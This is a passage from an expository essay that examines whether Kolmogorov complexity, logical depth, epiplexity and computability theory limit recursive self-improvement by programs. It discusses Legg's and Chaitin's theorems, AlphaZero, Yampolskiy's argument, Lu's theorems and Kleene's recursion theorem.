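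A program with very low complexity can also be very capable. Yudkowsky suggests that the entire universe may have a complexity of about 500 bits, or whatever the laws of physics require. A single planet is much more complex than the universe that contains it, because a program that prints only that planet must also specify where to find it. He imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves, develops science and builds a civilisation across many galaxies. Measured by K, this civilisation is far simpler than one human brain. The figures are guesses, and the simulation would need an enormous amount of computing time, but an argument that relies on K alone can't exclude such a program.

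The halting problem gives more mathematical support to the link between a program's complexity and what it can do. If a program can correctly determine whether each program up to a certain size will stop, a variant of the usual halting proof uses this solver to construct a program, slightly larger than the solver, on which it fails. The size limit therefore can't exceed the solver's complexity by more than a constant, so a solver that handles every program up to a sufficiently higher limit must be more complex.

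Yudkowsky calls it a non sequitur to infer that more complexity makes a solver better, since the proof only sets an upper limit on what a solver of a given size can do, and most solvers will fall far below it. A Turing machine with 500 states could at most solve the halting problem for machines of up to about 500 states, but he would "drop dead of shock" if one solved it for all machines of up to 50.

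He concedes that there is a limit. A self-improving mind with no senses should not be able to do more mathematics than an unimaginably large simulated civilisation could. For example, he doesn't expect it to solve the Busy Beaver problem for 100 states, which asks how long a 100-state machine can run before it stops. But this limit is so high that it gives no reason to expect a program on an actual computer to stop improving early.

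### Short ideal predictors and long flawed ones

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes a similar reply about prediction. A Bayesian predictor starts with a probability for each hypothesis and, as observations come in, shifts probability towards the hypotheses that fit them. The starting probabilities and the update rule completely specify its behaviour. In Ray Solomonoff's well-known scheme, which takes only a few lines to define, the hypotheses are all the programs that could have produced the observations, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

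A flawed predictor can be far more complex than a better one. If its mistakes follow no pattern, a full description of it must list each mistake and when it occurs. A better successor could therefore have lower Kolmogorov complexity than its parent.

A commenter on the post gives the example of a ball thrown over the surface of the Moon. One program stores a hundred measurements and draws straight lines between them. Another calculates a parabola from the ball's initial position and velocity and the Moon's gravity. If every number takes 32 bits, a hundred measurements of time and height take 6,400 bits, most of which may be incompressible because of small measurement errors. The parabola needs three numbers, or 96 bits. It gives better predictions between the measured points and works beyond the last one. A closed program could fit the parabola to its measurements and then delete them, which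 would make it a better predictor while reducing its complexity by thousands of bits.

These cases refute the claim that a more capable program always has a higher complexity. But Solomonoff's ideal predictor is not computable, and any program that approximates it is a different predictor with faults of its own. For computable predictors, a theorem connects complexity with one kind of capability.

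### Legg's prediction theorems

In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney cites Shane Legg's 2006 paper when he asks how simple a self-improving system could be. He suggests that the lower limit might be the complexity of the hardware or programming language, plus that of some model of the environment.

Legg considers infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor with unlimited time, memory and data sees the first symbols of a sequence and guesses the next one. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg defines the complexity K(p) of a predictor p as the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

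A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. The predictor that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s. If the sequence starts with a billion coin tosses, the predictor makes many mistakes at first and then none. So @atroyn's general idea, that a predictor must be as complex as whatever it predicts, is false even in this idealised setting.

Every predictor fails on some sequence that is about as simple as the predictor itself. Each symbol in this sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier symbols, so the predictor is wrong every time. A predictor that always guesses 0 gives 1111…, and one that guesses 0 at first and then repeats the last symbol it saw gives 101010… A program for the sequence needs only the predictor p and a few more instructions, so the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c,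 where the constant c accounts for those instructions.

Now suppose that a predictor p learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It doesn't learn the sequence constructed to contradict it, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. Since its complexity is also at most K(p) + c, it follows that

K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must therefore be highly complex itself. Legg also shows that such predictors exist and need only be slightly larger than n bits. His predictor stores the number h of programs of up to n bits that print forever. At each step, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough symbols, and then follows one whose output matches the sequence so far. Eventually, only the h endless programs print enough symbols, and those that generate a different sequence no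 longer match. Storing h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, and the rest of the program adds a constant. For n = 1,000, h takes about 1,021 bits.

Legg's lower bound supports a sound version of the pessimistic argument. This version defines a program's capability as the largest n for which the program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If the first version of a closed system has a complexity of ten million bits, its capability can never be much above ten million, and a million generations raise that limit by only about 30 bits. Under this definition, each additional bit of capability requires roughly one more bit of complexity in the program.

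The bound still does not show how close a program is to it. Suppose a predictor takes its first ten million guesses from a table of coin tosses and then always guesses 0. Its complexity is about ten million bits, yet it can't learn the sequence 010101… Almost any sensible rewrite would improve it enormously without exceeding the bound.

The sequences that require complex predictors are also very unusual, and Legg calls them practically impossible to compute. He proves that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence that some program can compute quickly enough. From some point on, the program must always reach the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, which allows about 10⁹⁰ steps for the 300th symbol. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, finds the first whose output matches those symbols, and predicts the symbol it outputs next. This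 would be far too slow in practice, but the predictor's complexity is a small constant.

The limit still applies to predictors that have to be fast. Legg points out that his lower bound also holds for measures of complexity that count time, because reversing a guess takes almost no extra work. A predictor with limited time for each guess will fail on a sequence that takes only slightly longer to generate than the guesses. However, such a sequence amounts to an opponent that runs a copy of the predictor and always does the opposite. Unlike the weather, a market or a military adversary might come close to doing this.

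### Chaitin's theorem and unprovable predictors

Legg also proves a result about what mathematics can establish, using a proof modeled on an incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. Chaitin proved that for every formal system that proves only true statements, there is a number L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity greater than L, even though all but finitely many strings do.

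The proof is similar to the proof that no program can compute K, except that the program searches through the system's proofs instead of calculating K. It looks for a proof that some string has a complexity above 10,000 bits, and prints the first such string it finds. If the axioms and the search code take 5,000 bits and the number 10,000 takes about 22, the whole program is about 5,022 bits long. If its search succeeded, it would print a string that no program of 10,000 bits or fewer can print. The search therefore never succeeds, and the system contains no such proof.

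The unprovable statements may still be almost certainly true. For a record of a million fair coin tosses, the chance that its complexity is 10,000 bits or less is below one in 2⁹⁸⁹⁹⁹⁹, yet this system can't prove, for any particular record, that its complexity is more than 10,000 bits.

Legg replaces the statement about a string with the statement that a certain predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A program that searches for a proof of such a statement and prints the predictor it finds needs a constant number of bits, plus about log n bits to specify n. But the predictor must have a complexity of about n, which for large n is more than a program of that length can print. So no such proof exists for large n, although infinitely many such predictors do. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine, the limit is on the order of n = 1,000.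 He expects developing very general predictors to become mainly experimental at some point.

A program that needs proof before it rewrites itself therefore can't use this standard to certify a powerful successor. But a proof can still show that one predictor learns more than another. Given a predictor P, let Q compute the sequence constructed to contradict P and predict its next symbol as long as the observed symbols match it. Once they differ, Q makes the same guesses as P. Q learns everything that P learns, and also one sequence on which P is always wrong. The proof is short and doesn't depend on how powerful P is.

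P can write Q without outside help, and Q can write its own successor in the same way. A closed system can therefore produce an endless series of provably better predictors, whose complexity grows no faster than the logarithmic bound allows. The improvement is also very small, since each generation is guaranteed to gain only one sequence, which is unlikely to be useful.

### Facts that a program has to observe

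Part of the pessimistic argument does not depend on any general link between complexity and capability. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times in another room and writes down the results. The record almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. A closed program of 10,000 bits can't print it, and neither can any successor it could produce in a realistic number of generations. To make up the missing 990,000 bits through the log n term, n would have to be about 2⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

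De Blanc's copier would eventually produce a machine whose model number, written in binary, is exactly the record of the tosses. But that machine is one of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and nothing inside the system identifies it. That information can come only from someone who has seen the tosses.

A larger program would not help unless its extra bits were related to the coin. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) cites two results that make this precise. The data-processing inequality, from probabilistic information theory, limits how much any processing of data can reveal about its source. Leonid Levin's non-growth results set a similar limit for information measured by program length.

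In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) use Kolmogorov complexity to argue that a system with a fixed starting state and fixed rules can't generate a history that contains irreducible new information. They add that connecting a finite number of finite agents does not remove the limit, as one would expect, since a closed group of programs is equivalent to one larger closed program. They conclude that further growth requires a lasting external memory. But if the memory starts blank and only the agents write to it, it is part of the same closed system and the original bound applies.

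Human learning suggests how much information may have to come from outside. Mahoney estimated that people can learn about 10⁹ bits, while their genes contain only about 10⁷. If the learned bits are incompressible, about 99 per cent of them must have entered through the senses. McCabe considered the whole question moot for actual devices because their input has a huge complexity.

Observation is much less necessary in mathematics. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that looking at the stars helps people locate themselves in the universe, but teaches them little mathematics that they could not have learned from a large enough simulation. A program that contains the rules of chess has all the information needed to work out the best move in any position, but not to work out who won last year's world championship.

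## What computation adds when no information comes in

A chess program that contains only the rules could find the best move in a given position by exhaustive search, but this could take longer than the age of the universe. Suppose the program completes the search and stores the answer. It can then play the move at once, but its Kolmogorov complexity has hardly changed. A measure of what the search added must therefore take computation time into account.

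### Stored answers and recomputation

Suppose the solution to a puzzle is a string x of 1,000 bits, and two programs can print it. The search program contains the puzzle and tries every 1,000-bit string until one fits. It is only 300 bits long but needs about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. The lookup program contains x and 50 bits of code to print it, so it is 1,050 bits long and needs about 1,000 steps, or 2¹⁰. The search program is the better description if only length counts. Levin's Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, which gives 1,300 for the search program and 1,060 for the lookup program, so by this measure it is better to store the answer than to work it out again.

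Kt is still lenient about time. If a cleverer search program of the same length needed 2⁶⁰ steps, its total would be only 360, although a computer that performs a billion steps a second would take about 36 years to run it. Time-bounded complexity is stricter, because it sets a deadline of t steps:

Kᵗ(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x within t steps }.

Kᵗ is a different measure from Levin's Kt, despite the similar symbol. With a deadline of a trillion steps, both searches are too slow, so Kᵗ(x) is 1,050 bits unless some other short program is fast enough.

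Kᵗ(x) is a property of the string, so it stays the same when a program solves the puzzle. The gain appears in the conditional version, Kᵗ(x | y), which Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues also define in *Computational Depth*. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps when it can read y. Let P be a program that contains the puzzle, and let Q be the same program after it has found and stored x. A program that can read Q needs only a few dozen bits of code to copy out x, while one that can read only P still needs about 1,050 bits to print x within t steps. Without the time limit, a short program can get x from either text, so K does not measure the roughly 1,000 bits that the search saved. The saving applies only to this answer, so it is useful only if the puzzle comes up again.

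### Logical depth and computational depth

In 1988, Charles Bennett of IBM proposed logical depth, the time that near-shortest programs need to produce an object, as a measure of the computing time that has gone into it. In the form that Antunes and colleagues use,

depth_s(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and ℓ(p) < K(x) + s }.

The significance level s determines how close in length p has to be to the shortest program. In the puzzle example, suppose K(x) is 300 and the original search program and the lookup program are the only two worth considering. At any significance level up to 750 bits, the lookup program is too long to qualify, and the depth of x is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Above 750 bits, the lookup program qualifies, and the depth drops to about 1,000 steps.

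If only the shortest program counted, depth would be erratic, because a program one bit longer might be a billion times faster and might be the shortest on another universal machine. According to the post *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), the significance level s makes depth stable under small changes to the object or the machine. The significance level also indicates how strong the evidence is that an object came from a long computation. Anyone who claims that the object arose quickly must assume at least s extra bits of program, and each extra bit halves the probability that coin tosses would produce that program.

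Antunes and colleagues introduced computational depth as a simpler alternative to logical depth. It is the difference between a string's time-bounded and unbounded complexity, Kᵗ(x) − K(x). Computational depth is measured in bits and logical depth in steps, but both describe what *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues, 2008) calls a tradeoff between computation time and excess program length. The table compares three 1,000-bit strings, using invented but plausible program lengths, a deadline of a trillion steps and a significance level of 100 bits.

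| String | K | Kᵗ | Computational depth | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1,050 bits | 1,050 bits | 0 bits | About 1,000 steps |
| All ones | 60 bits | 60 bits | 0 bits | About 1,000 steps |
| Solution to the puzzle | 300 bits | 1,050 bits | 750 bits | About 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |

The coin tosses are complex but shallow, since the shortest program that prints them is also the quickest. The string of ones is simple and shallow. Only the solution is deep, because every short program that prints it is slow.

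A deep object can be useless. One example is the first 1,000-bit string, in numerical order, that no program of up to 998 bits can print within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Such a string must exist, because there are fewer than half as many of these programs as there are 1,000-bit strings. A short program can find the string by running every program of up to 998 bits for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, so the string's K is low. It is still extremely deep, because any program that prints it within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps must have at least 999 bits. A closed program could produce this string with enough time, but the string has no evident use.

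Antunes and colleagues use the same idea to prove that there are many deep strings. More than half of all 1,000-bit strings are not outputs of those programs. If these strings are listed in order, 500 bits are enough to identify any of the first 2⁵⁰⁰ by its position. At least 2⁵⁰⁰ strings of this length therefore have a computational depth of about 500 bits, less a term that grows with the logarithm of the length.

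### The slow-growth law

Bennett also proved, in his slow-growth law, that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

The proof is easiest to follow with Bennett's original definition, which differs slightly from the one above. An object is deep if every program that prints it quickly contains at least s bits of padding, meaning that a program at least s bits shorter could print that program's text. Suppose p is a program that quickly prints a shallow object x and has only 10 bits of padding, and q is a fast, 200-bit process that turns x into y. Running p and then q prints y in their combined time. Even if all of q is padding, the pair contains at most about 210 bits of it. At any significance level above about 210 bits, the depth of y is therefore no more than that combined time. If q consists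 of coin tosses, it can be much longer, but y can be deep only if the tosses happen to be compressible, and each extra bit of compression halves the chance of that.

The whole history of a closed program is a process of this kind, in which q needs only to specify how many steps to run. After T steps, the depth of anything the program has produced can exceed the depth of its initial text by little more than T. A closed program can therefore gain depth, but only by running longer. The law still applies if the program rewrites its own code, because the rewriting is part of the same computation. Running longer doesn't guarantee a gain, however. A program that counts to 2⁶⁰ one step at a time runs for decades, but a tiny program can print that number at once.

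The law does not limit how useful a short computation can be. A program that runs for one minute gains at most a minute's worth of depth, but in that minute it might find a method that cuts a calculation from a year to a second.

Similar laws hold for some other versions of depth. In *Feasible Depth*, Doty and Moser (2007) prove a slow-growth law for two versions that limit computing power, one based on finite-state machines and the other on polynomial time. In *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find*, Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006) show that no efficient procedure can increase a string's computational depth if certain standard assumptions about hard problems are true, and that the result needs an assumption of this type.

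### AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero gained a great deal from computation with very little outside information. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. A neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The network starts with random parameters, so the first games are random play. A search uses the network's outputs to explore possible continuations, with 800 simulations per move during training. After each game, training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result.

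AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, over 44 million games and 700,000 updates of its network. The team used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. After four hours, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program that people had refined by hand, in play at one second per move. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

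The rules and the training code determine the final player almost completely. Chance determines the rest, because the initial parameters and some training moves are random, and thousands of chips working in parallel may finish their games in a different order each time. If the order is fixed and the random seed counts as part of the program, the logarithmic bound applies, so 700,000 updates can add only about 30 bits, plus a constant, to the program's complexity.

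The trained program plays far better than the untrained one. The untrained program could in principle recreate the trained network before its first move, but it would have to repeat nine hours of work on more than 5,000 chips. That is about 164 million chip-seconds, counting all the chips alike, while a one-second move on the four chips that AlphaZero used in evaluation games takes four chip-seconds.

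Time-bounded complexity with a deadline of one second captures this difference. The training code is far too slow to meet the deadline, so unless there is some shortcut to the same network, the description has to contain the network itself. Kt doesn't capture the difference well because it adds the logarithm of the running time. Even if training took 10²³ steps, that would be only 76 bits, far less than the space needed to store the network, so the training code would still be the better description of the trained player.

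The trained network is probably also logically deep, though nobody has proved that no short program can print it quickly. Its depth would not explain why it plays well. If a programming error had swapped wins and losses, training would have taken just as long and the network would presumably be just as deep, but it would be skilled at losing instead of winning.

AlphaZero's designers supplied slightly more than the rules. They matched the network's structure to the grid of the board, scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and ended very long chess and shogi games as draws. They supplied no human games, but AlphaZero frequently played each of the 12 most popular human openings during its training, so nine hours of computation recovered some of what people had learned over centuries of play.

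### Epiplexity

AlphaZero is one of the puzzles that motivate *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). By classical measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet its network holds megabytes of information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the classical assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power, and they propose two measures for an observer with limited time.

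Both measures come from the cheapest two-part description of some data X, which consists of a model and whatever the model fails to predict. A model is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible outcome and runs within a time limit T. An outcome with a probability of 1/8 takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to specify, so good predictions make the data cheap to describe. Let P* be the model that minimises the total

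ℓ(P) + E[log 1/P(X)],

where E is the average over the possible data. Then

S_T(X) = ℓ(P*) and H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer can extract from the data within the time limit. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. For coin tosses, the best model is a very short program that gives every outcome the same probability, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is as high as possible. For a repeating pattern such as 010101…, both are small.

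A deterministic program can greatly increase time-bounded entropy. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a generator raises the entropy by nearly the difference in length between the output and the seed, so stretching a 256-bit seed into a million bits adds almost a million bits of entropy. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which is widely believed but unproven. However, an observer without the seed can learn almost nothing from the output, and the output's epiplexity stays close to a small constant.

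Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to find out when computation also creates structure. Bennett (2018) also uses them as an example of self-organisation in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*. The simplest cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues ran three of them for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, and trained neural networks, of the kind used for language, to predict the last row from the first.

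With rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the networks soon predicted perfectly. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, and only this rule produced high epiplexity. The three programs are almost identical and run for the same number of steps, so the difference depends on what they compute, not on their length or running time.

These figures are estimates, because nobody can search through all possible models. A simple method plots the network's prediction error during training and estimates the amount learned as the area between the curve and its final level. A more rigorous method usually gives values several times smaller, but the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

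Rearranging data can also increase epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. K is the same for both formats, up to a constant. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder than working out the position from the moves, and the position-first format had higher epiplexity at large computing budgets. After further training on new tasks, both groups of networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the position-first format were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

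There is a fixed limit on how much a short program can add to Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues think epiplexity probably has no such limit, even if the observer has more time than the program that generated the data, but they have not proved this. They do prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. This lower bound grows very slowly, so the evidence that computation can create large amounts of structure comes from the experiments.

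Finzi and colleagues point out that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on a given task, because the structure a network learns may be irrelevant to that task. Prediction can even improve while epiplexity falls. In another experiment with rule 54, networks that had to predict the final row directly found increasingly elaborate regularities as their computing budget grew, and the measured epiplexity rose. Above a certain budget, networks that worked through the intermediate rows gave a shorter total description of the data, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because they had learned the simple rule. A program that used epiplexity as its improvement criterion would have rejected the switch to these networks.

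## Whether a program can build something more capable than itself

AlphaZero seems to have made itself more capable, going from random play to beating a champion chess program within nine hours. One argument against recursive self-improvement implies that this can't happen. According to Yampolskiy, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the new one.

### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

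He offers a short proof, which runs as follows:

1. Let R be a program that can't solve a certain problem X.
2. Suppose that R modifies its own code and can then solve X.
3. The modification could be part of the process of solving X, so R could solve X after all.
4. This contradicts the starting assumption, so R can't make any modification that would let it solve X.

The proof depends on what "can solve X" means. In the ordinary sense, a program can solve X if it prints the solution when run unmodified on X. R can't do this, but the modified program can. They are different programs, so there is no contradiction.

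The third line produces one only by switching to a wider sense, in which R can solve X if running R eventually leads to a solution, through any number of rewrites. A program can then solve anything its successors solve. But in this sense, the first line already assumes that running R never leads to a solution, however R changes its code. The conclusion that R cannot reach a solution by rewriting itself follows, but it only restates part of that assumption.

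In the wider sense, the untrained AlphaZero could already beat Stockfish, because its training code produces a player that does. The same reasoning would imply that nobody can learn to swim, because a beginner who will be able to swim after lessons would count as able to swim already. Yampolskiy describes the result as the impossibility of "intentional" self-improvement, but the proof does not depend on intention and would apply equally to a program that changed its code at random.

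He also compares intelligence to energy, and suggests that a program can't produce more of it for the same reason that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. This assumes that intelligence is conserved, which is what the argument needs to show. Physicists have a conservation law for energy, with units and measurements, but there is no known equivalent for the ability to solve problems.

### Adding a time limit

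Elsewhere in the same paper, Yampolskiy counts solving the same problems faster as a form of improvement. His proof sets no time limit, so it doesn't account for this kind of improvement. Suppose "P can solve X" means P prints the solution within t steps. P needs s steps to write a successor Q, and Q needs q steps to solve X, so P needs s + q steps to solve X by writing and running Q. If P has no quicker method, and t is at least q but less than s + q, then Q can solve X and P can't, although P wrote Q without help.

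What is left of the argument is a point about costs. The ancestor has to pay for building its successor, and for a single problem this may not be worthwhile. If P takes p steps per problem by its old method, writing Q saves time over n similar problems when

s + nq < np, or n > s / (p − q).

Suppose P takes an hour per problem, Q takes a second, and writing Q takes ten days. The rewrite saves time overall if there are at least 241 problems. Over a million problems, it saves about 114 years.

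Hall tries to distinguish speed from ability, because a slower computer can compute everything a faster one can. But he also imagines a human-level program running a thousand times as fast as a person, which could read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes. He finds it difficult not to consider such a program strictly more powerful than a human.

### What computability theory proves

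The wider sense of "can solve" does support a theorem. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) considers decision tasks, which ask a yes-or-no question about each natural number, such as whether it is prime. A program decides a task if it stops with the right answer for every number. It may consult a resource A, an idealised source of answers to some fixed set of questions. C(A) is the class of tasks that some program with access to A can decide. If A provides nothing, these are the computable tasks.

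Lu describes a self-improving system by its complete state, which includes the part that solves problems, the stored data, the tests, the part that proposes rewrites, and even the interpreter that runs the code. All of these may change, provided that a program with access to A can compute each state from the previous one. As with Turing's universal machine, one fixed program can then simulate the system's whole history step by step, so any task the system decides was in C(A) from the start. This holds even if the number of rewrites has no upper limit and varies from question to question, so the system cannot decide the halting problem without outside resources.

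The theorem covers the choice of a successor as well as the successor itself. This is essential because producing a more capable program is trivial, and the difficulty is in identifying it. For any yes-or-no question, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, so a program that writes both has written a correct one without answering the question. Likewise, a program that prints every possible text in order will eventually print every possible program, including any that are far better than itself.

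A second theorem covers systems that can also consult an outside resource E, such as a teacher or an experiment. Everything such a system decides lies in C(A ⊕ E), where A ⊕ E combines the two resources into one. If a program can compute E's answers from A, this class equals C(A). Otherwise it may be larger, even if the system's code never changes, because a program that merely passes questions to E can decide whatever E decides. Anyone claiming that a system outgrew its starting resources by its own efforts must therefore include everything it consulted in the accounting, and what counts as outside depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

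A fixed file, such as a finite set of training data, never enlarges the class, however large the file is, because a program could have contained it from the beginning. An example shows how coarse this makes the classes. Suppose a teacher secretly selects some of the last three binary digit positions and, for any number it is given, says whether an odd number of the selected digits are ones. There are eight possible selections, and each gives a task that a one-line program can decide. A program that doesn't know the selection can only guess. If it asks about 1, 2 and 4, each answer shows whether one of the three positions is selected, so it can then answer correctly for every number. The program is now right about infinitely many numbers where it could only guess before, but the class is unchanged.

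Lu states explicitly that the theorems do not limit practical improvement. The classes do not account for time or memory, so a much better program may lie in the same class as the one it replaces. For example, a program with a slow method for some task can store its answers in a growing table, so the range of questions it answers quickly can expand forever. No benchmark could show that a system had left its class, because every finite list of answers fits some computable task.

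A program that can revise its answers can eventually be right about whether any given program stops, which is impossible if every answer must be final. It first answers "runs forever", keeps running the given program in the background, and switches to "stops" if that program stops. The answer changes at most once. This doesn't solve the halting problem in the usual sense, because there is no general way to know whether an answer of "runs forever" is final.

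### Wiedermann's argument

Some uncomputable tasks are harder than others, and the arithmetical hierarchy sorts them by the form of their definitions. A program stops if there is a time by which it has stopped. This definition needs one "there is" followed by something that can be checked, so the halting problem is in the class Σ₁. A program stops on only finitely many inputs if there is a number N such that, for every input above N and every time t, the program has not stopped on that input by time t. This definition needs a "there is" followed by a "for every", so the task of deciding whether a program meets it is in Σ₂. Some tasks in Σ₂ would remain undecidable even for a program that could look up the answer to any halting question.

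In 2012, the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used this hierarchy to argue against superintelligence. He models a mind as an infinite sequence of finite machines. Each machine interacts with its surroundings for a while, then passes some of its states to the next, which may be larger and follow different rules. The sequence need not be one that a program could generate, so the whole can do things that no Turing machine can. Wiedermann finds an infinite hierarchy of such systems and argues that human-level intelligence lies no higher than Σ₂. Some problems in that class grow in difficulty faster than any computable function, so he concludes that even exponential growth in computing power would not be enough to solve them or to reach superintelligence. In Yampolskiy's summary, future machines will solve the problems people can solve, only faster and more reliably. Machines more powerful than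 Turing machines are possible in theory, but nobody can build them because the information they need can't be computed.

The extra power in this model comes entirely from the choice of sequence. In an example from Lu, each resource in an infinite list gives the same answer to every question, either always "yes" or always "no". Each resource is trivial, but the pattern of yeses and noes along the list could encode the solution to the halting problem. Similarly, none of Wiedermann's finite machines adds uncomputable power by itself. If some computable process determines how each machine gives rise to the next, the simulation theorem applies and the system can do no more than a Turing machine. Wiedermann's argument therefore needs a reason to believe that human development or evolution supplies uncomputable information in a usable form.

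An upper bound also doesn't show how capable a program is, since even a pocket calculator lies below Σ₂. Nobody has shown that people could decide the halting problem for all programs, even with unlimited time, so human abilities may well lie in the lowest class, along with those of every existing computer. In that case, a machine could surpass people at every task without leaving that class, just as AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish at chess.

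### Self-knowledge and the Munchausen obstacle

A program might also fail to improve itself because it can't understand itself. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A system capable of recursive self-improvement may have to be more complex than it can understand. A squirrel, for example, can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. Even a system that starts out understanding itself completely might lose that ability as it improves, if the difficulty of understanding itself grows faster than its intelligence.

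He also argues that a system needs all of its memory to model itself completely, which leaves none to record the result. If it writes the result to an external memory, that memory becomes part of the system, so the model must include it too. The system then needs a model of itself modelling itself, and so on without end.

The recursion theorem, which the mathematician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, partly answers whether a program can build something more capable than itself. Let f be any computable procedure that turns every program text into a program text. The theorem states that there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e), the program that f makes from e's text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) base a theory of self-improvement on this theorem in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*.

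The proof constructs e in three steps:

- For any program u, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own text, treats the output as a program, and runs that program on whatever input it has received.
- Let v be the program that, given a text u, prints f(d(u)).
- Let e be d(v).

When e receives an input, it first runs v on v's own text. This prints f(d(v)), which is f(e). Then e runs f(e) on the input, as the theorem requires.

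This gives a program access to its own code. Suppose f(x) is a program that has x stored as data and does some job with it, such as counting the characters in x or looking for slow passages. Then e does that job on its own text, without receiving the text as input. If the job is to simulate x for at most T steps, e simulates itself. Without the limit, the simulation might never finish.

The limit also ends the regress. Suppose a program simulates a copy of itself for a million steps, and each simulated step takes ten real ones. The copy starts simulating a copy of its own but gets through only 100,000 of its steps, and the copy inside that one gets through 10,000. The seventh copy runs for only one step, which isn't enough to simulate another. The program need not run out of memory either. If it occupies a small part of the computer's memory, there is room for a second copy, and it can describe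 the rest, which is blank, in a few words.

Yampolskiy is right that a program can't, in general, predict its own output before computing it. If programs always could, someone could write one that predicts its output and then produces a different one, which would make the prediction wrong. But many improvements don't need such a prediction. For example, a compiler can replace a slow instruction with a faster equivalent without running the program.

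Kleene's theorem contains a limit on self-improvement as well. Suppose f is a procedure for improving programs, and f(x) is the improved version of x. By the theorem, some program e gives the same outputs as its improved version. So no computable procedure can improve what every program computes, although it may still make all of them faster. (The equation that Zhang and colleagues first give for their self-improving program runs into this problem, since it makes the program equivalent to its own rewrite. Their formal definition, in which the program prints its rewrite, avoids it.)

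The theorem gives a program access to its own text but doesn't ensure that the program understands it. Yampolskiy observes that programmers have access to their DNA, yet can't work out how it produces their intelligence. The Munchausen obstacle therefore remains possible, though he doesn't prove that any particular system faces it. It would matter less if a program could improve one part at a time, or try out changes that it doesn't fully understand. Natural selection, for example, produced squirrel and human brains through a process that required no understanding of how they work.

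### The introspection threshold

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, but living organisms have evolved into more complex organisms. He suggested that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. He associated this threshold with the ability to reproduce.

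Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine carries a tape that describes all of its other parts. One component copies the tape. Another reads a tape and builds the machine it describes from loose parts, and a controller attaches the copy to the new machine. The machine uses its description both as instructions and as something to copy, much as a program that prints its own source code does.

Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement. A program above it contains a description of itself, simulates itself for a limited time, evaluates the result and modifies its code accordingly. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure, and say that even then its performance may not keep improving.

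Two related theorems are weaker than they sound. One is that a program with this structure can turn itself into any other program. In the proof, the program accepts every change without testing it and counts through all possible texts until it reaches the desired one. In practice, this would be as hopeless as brute-force search. The proof shows only that the improved program is somewhere on the list, which was already certain because the list contains every possible text.

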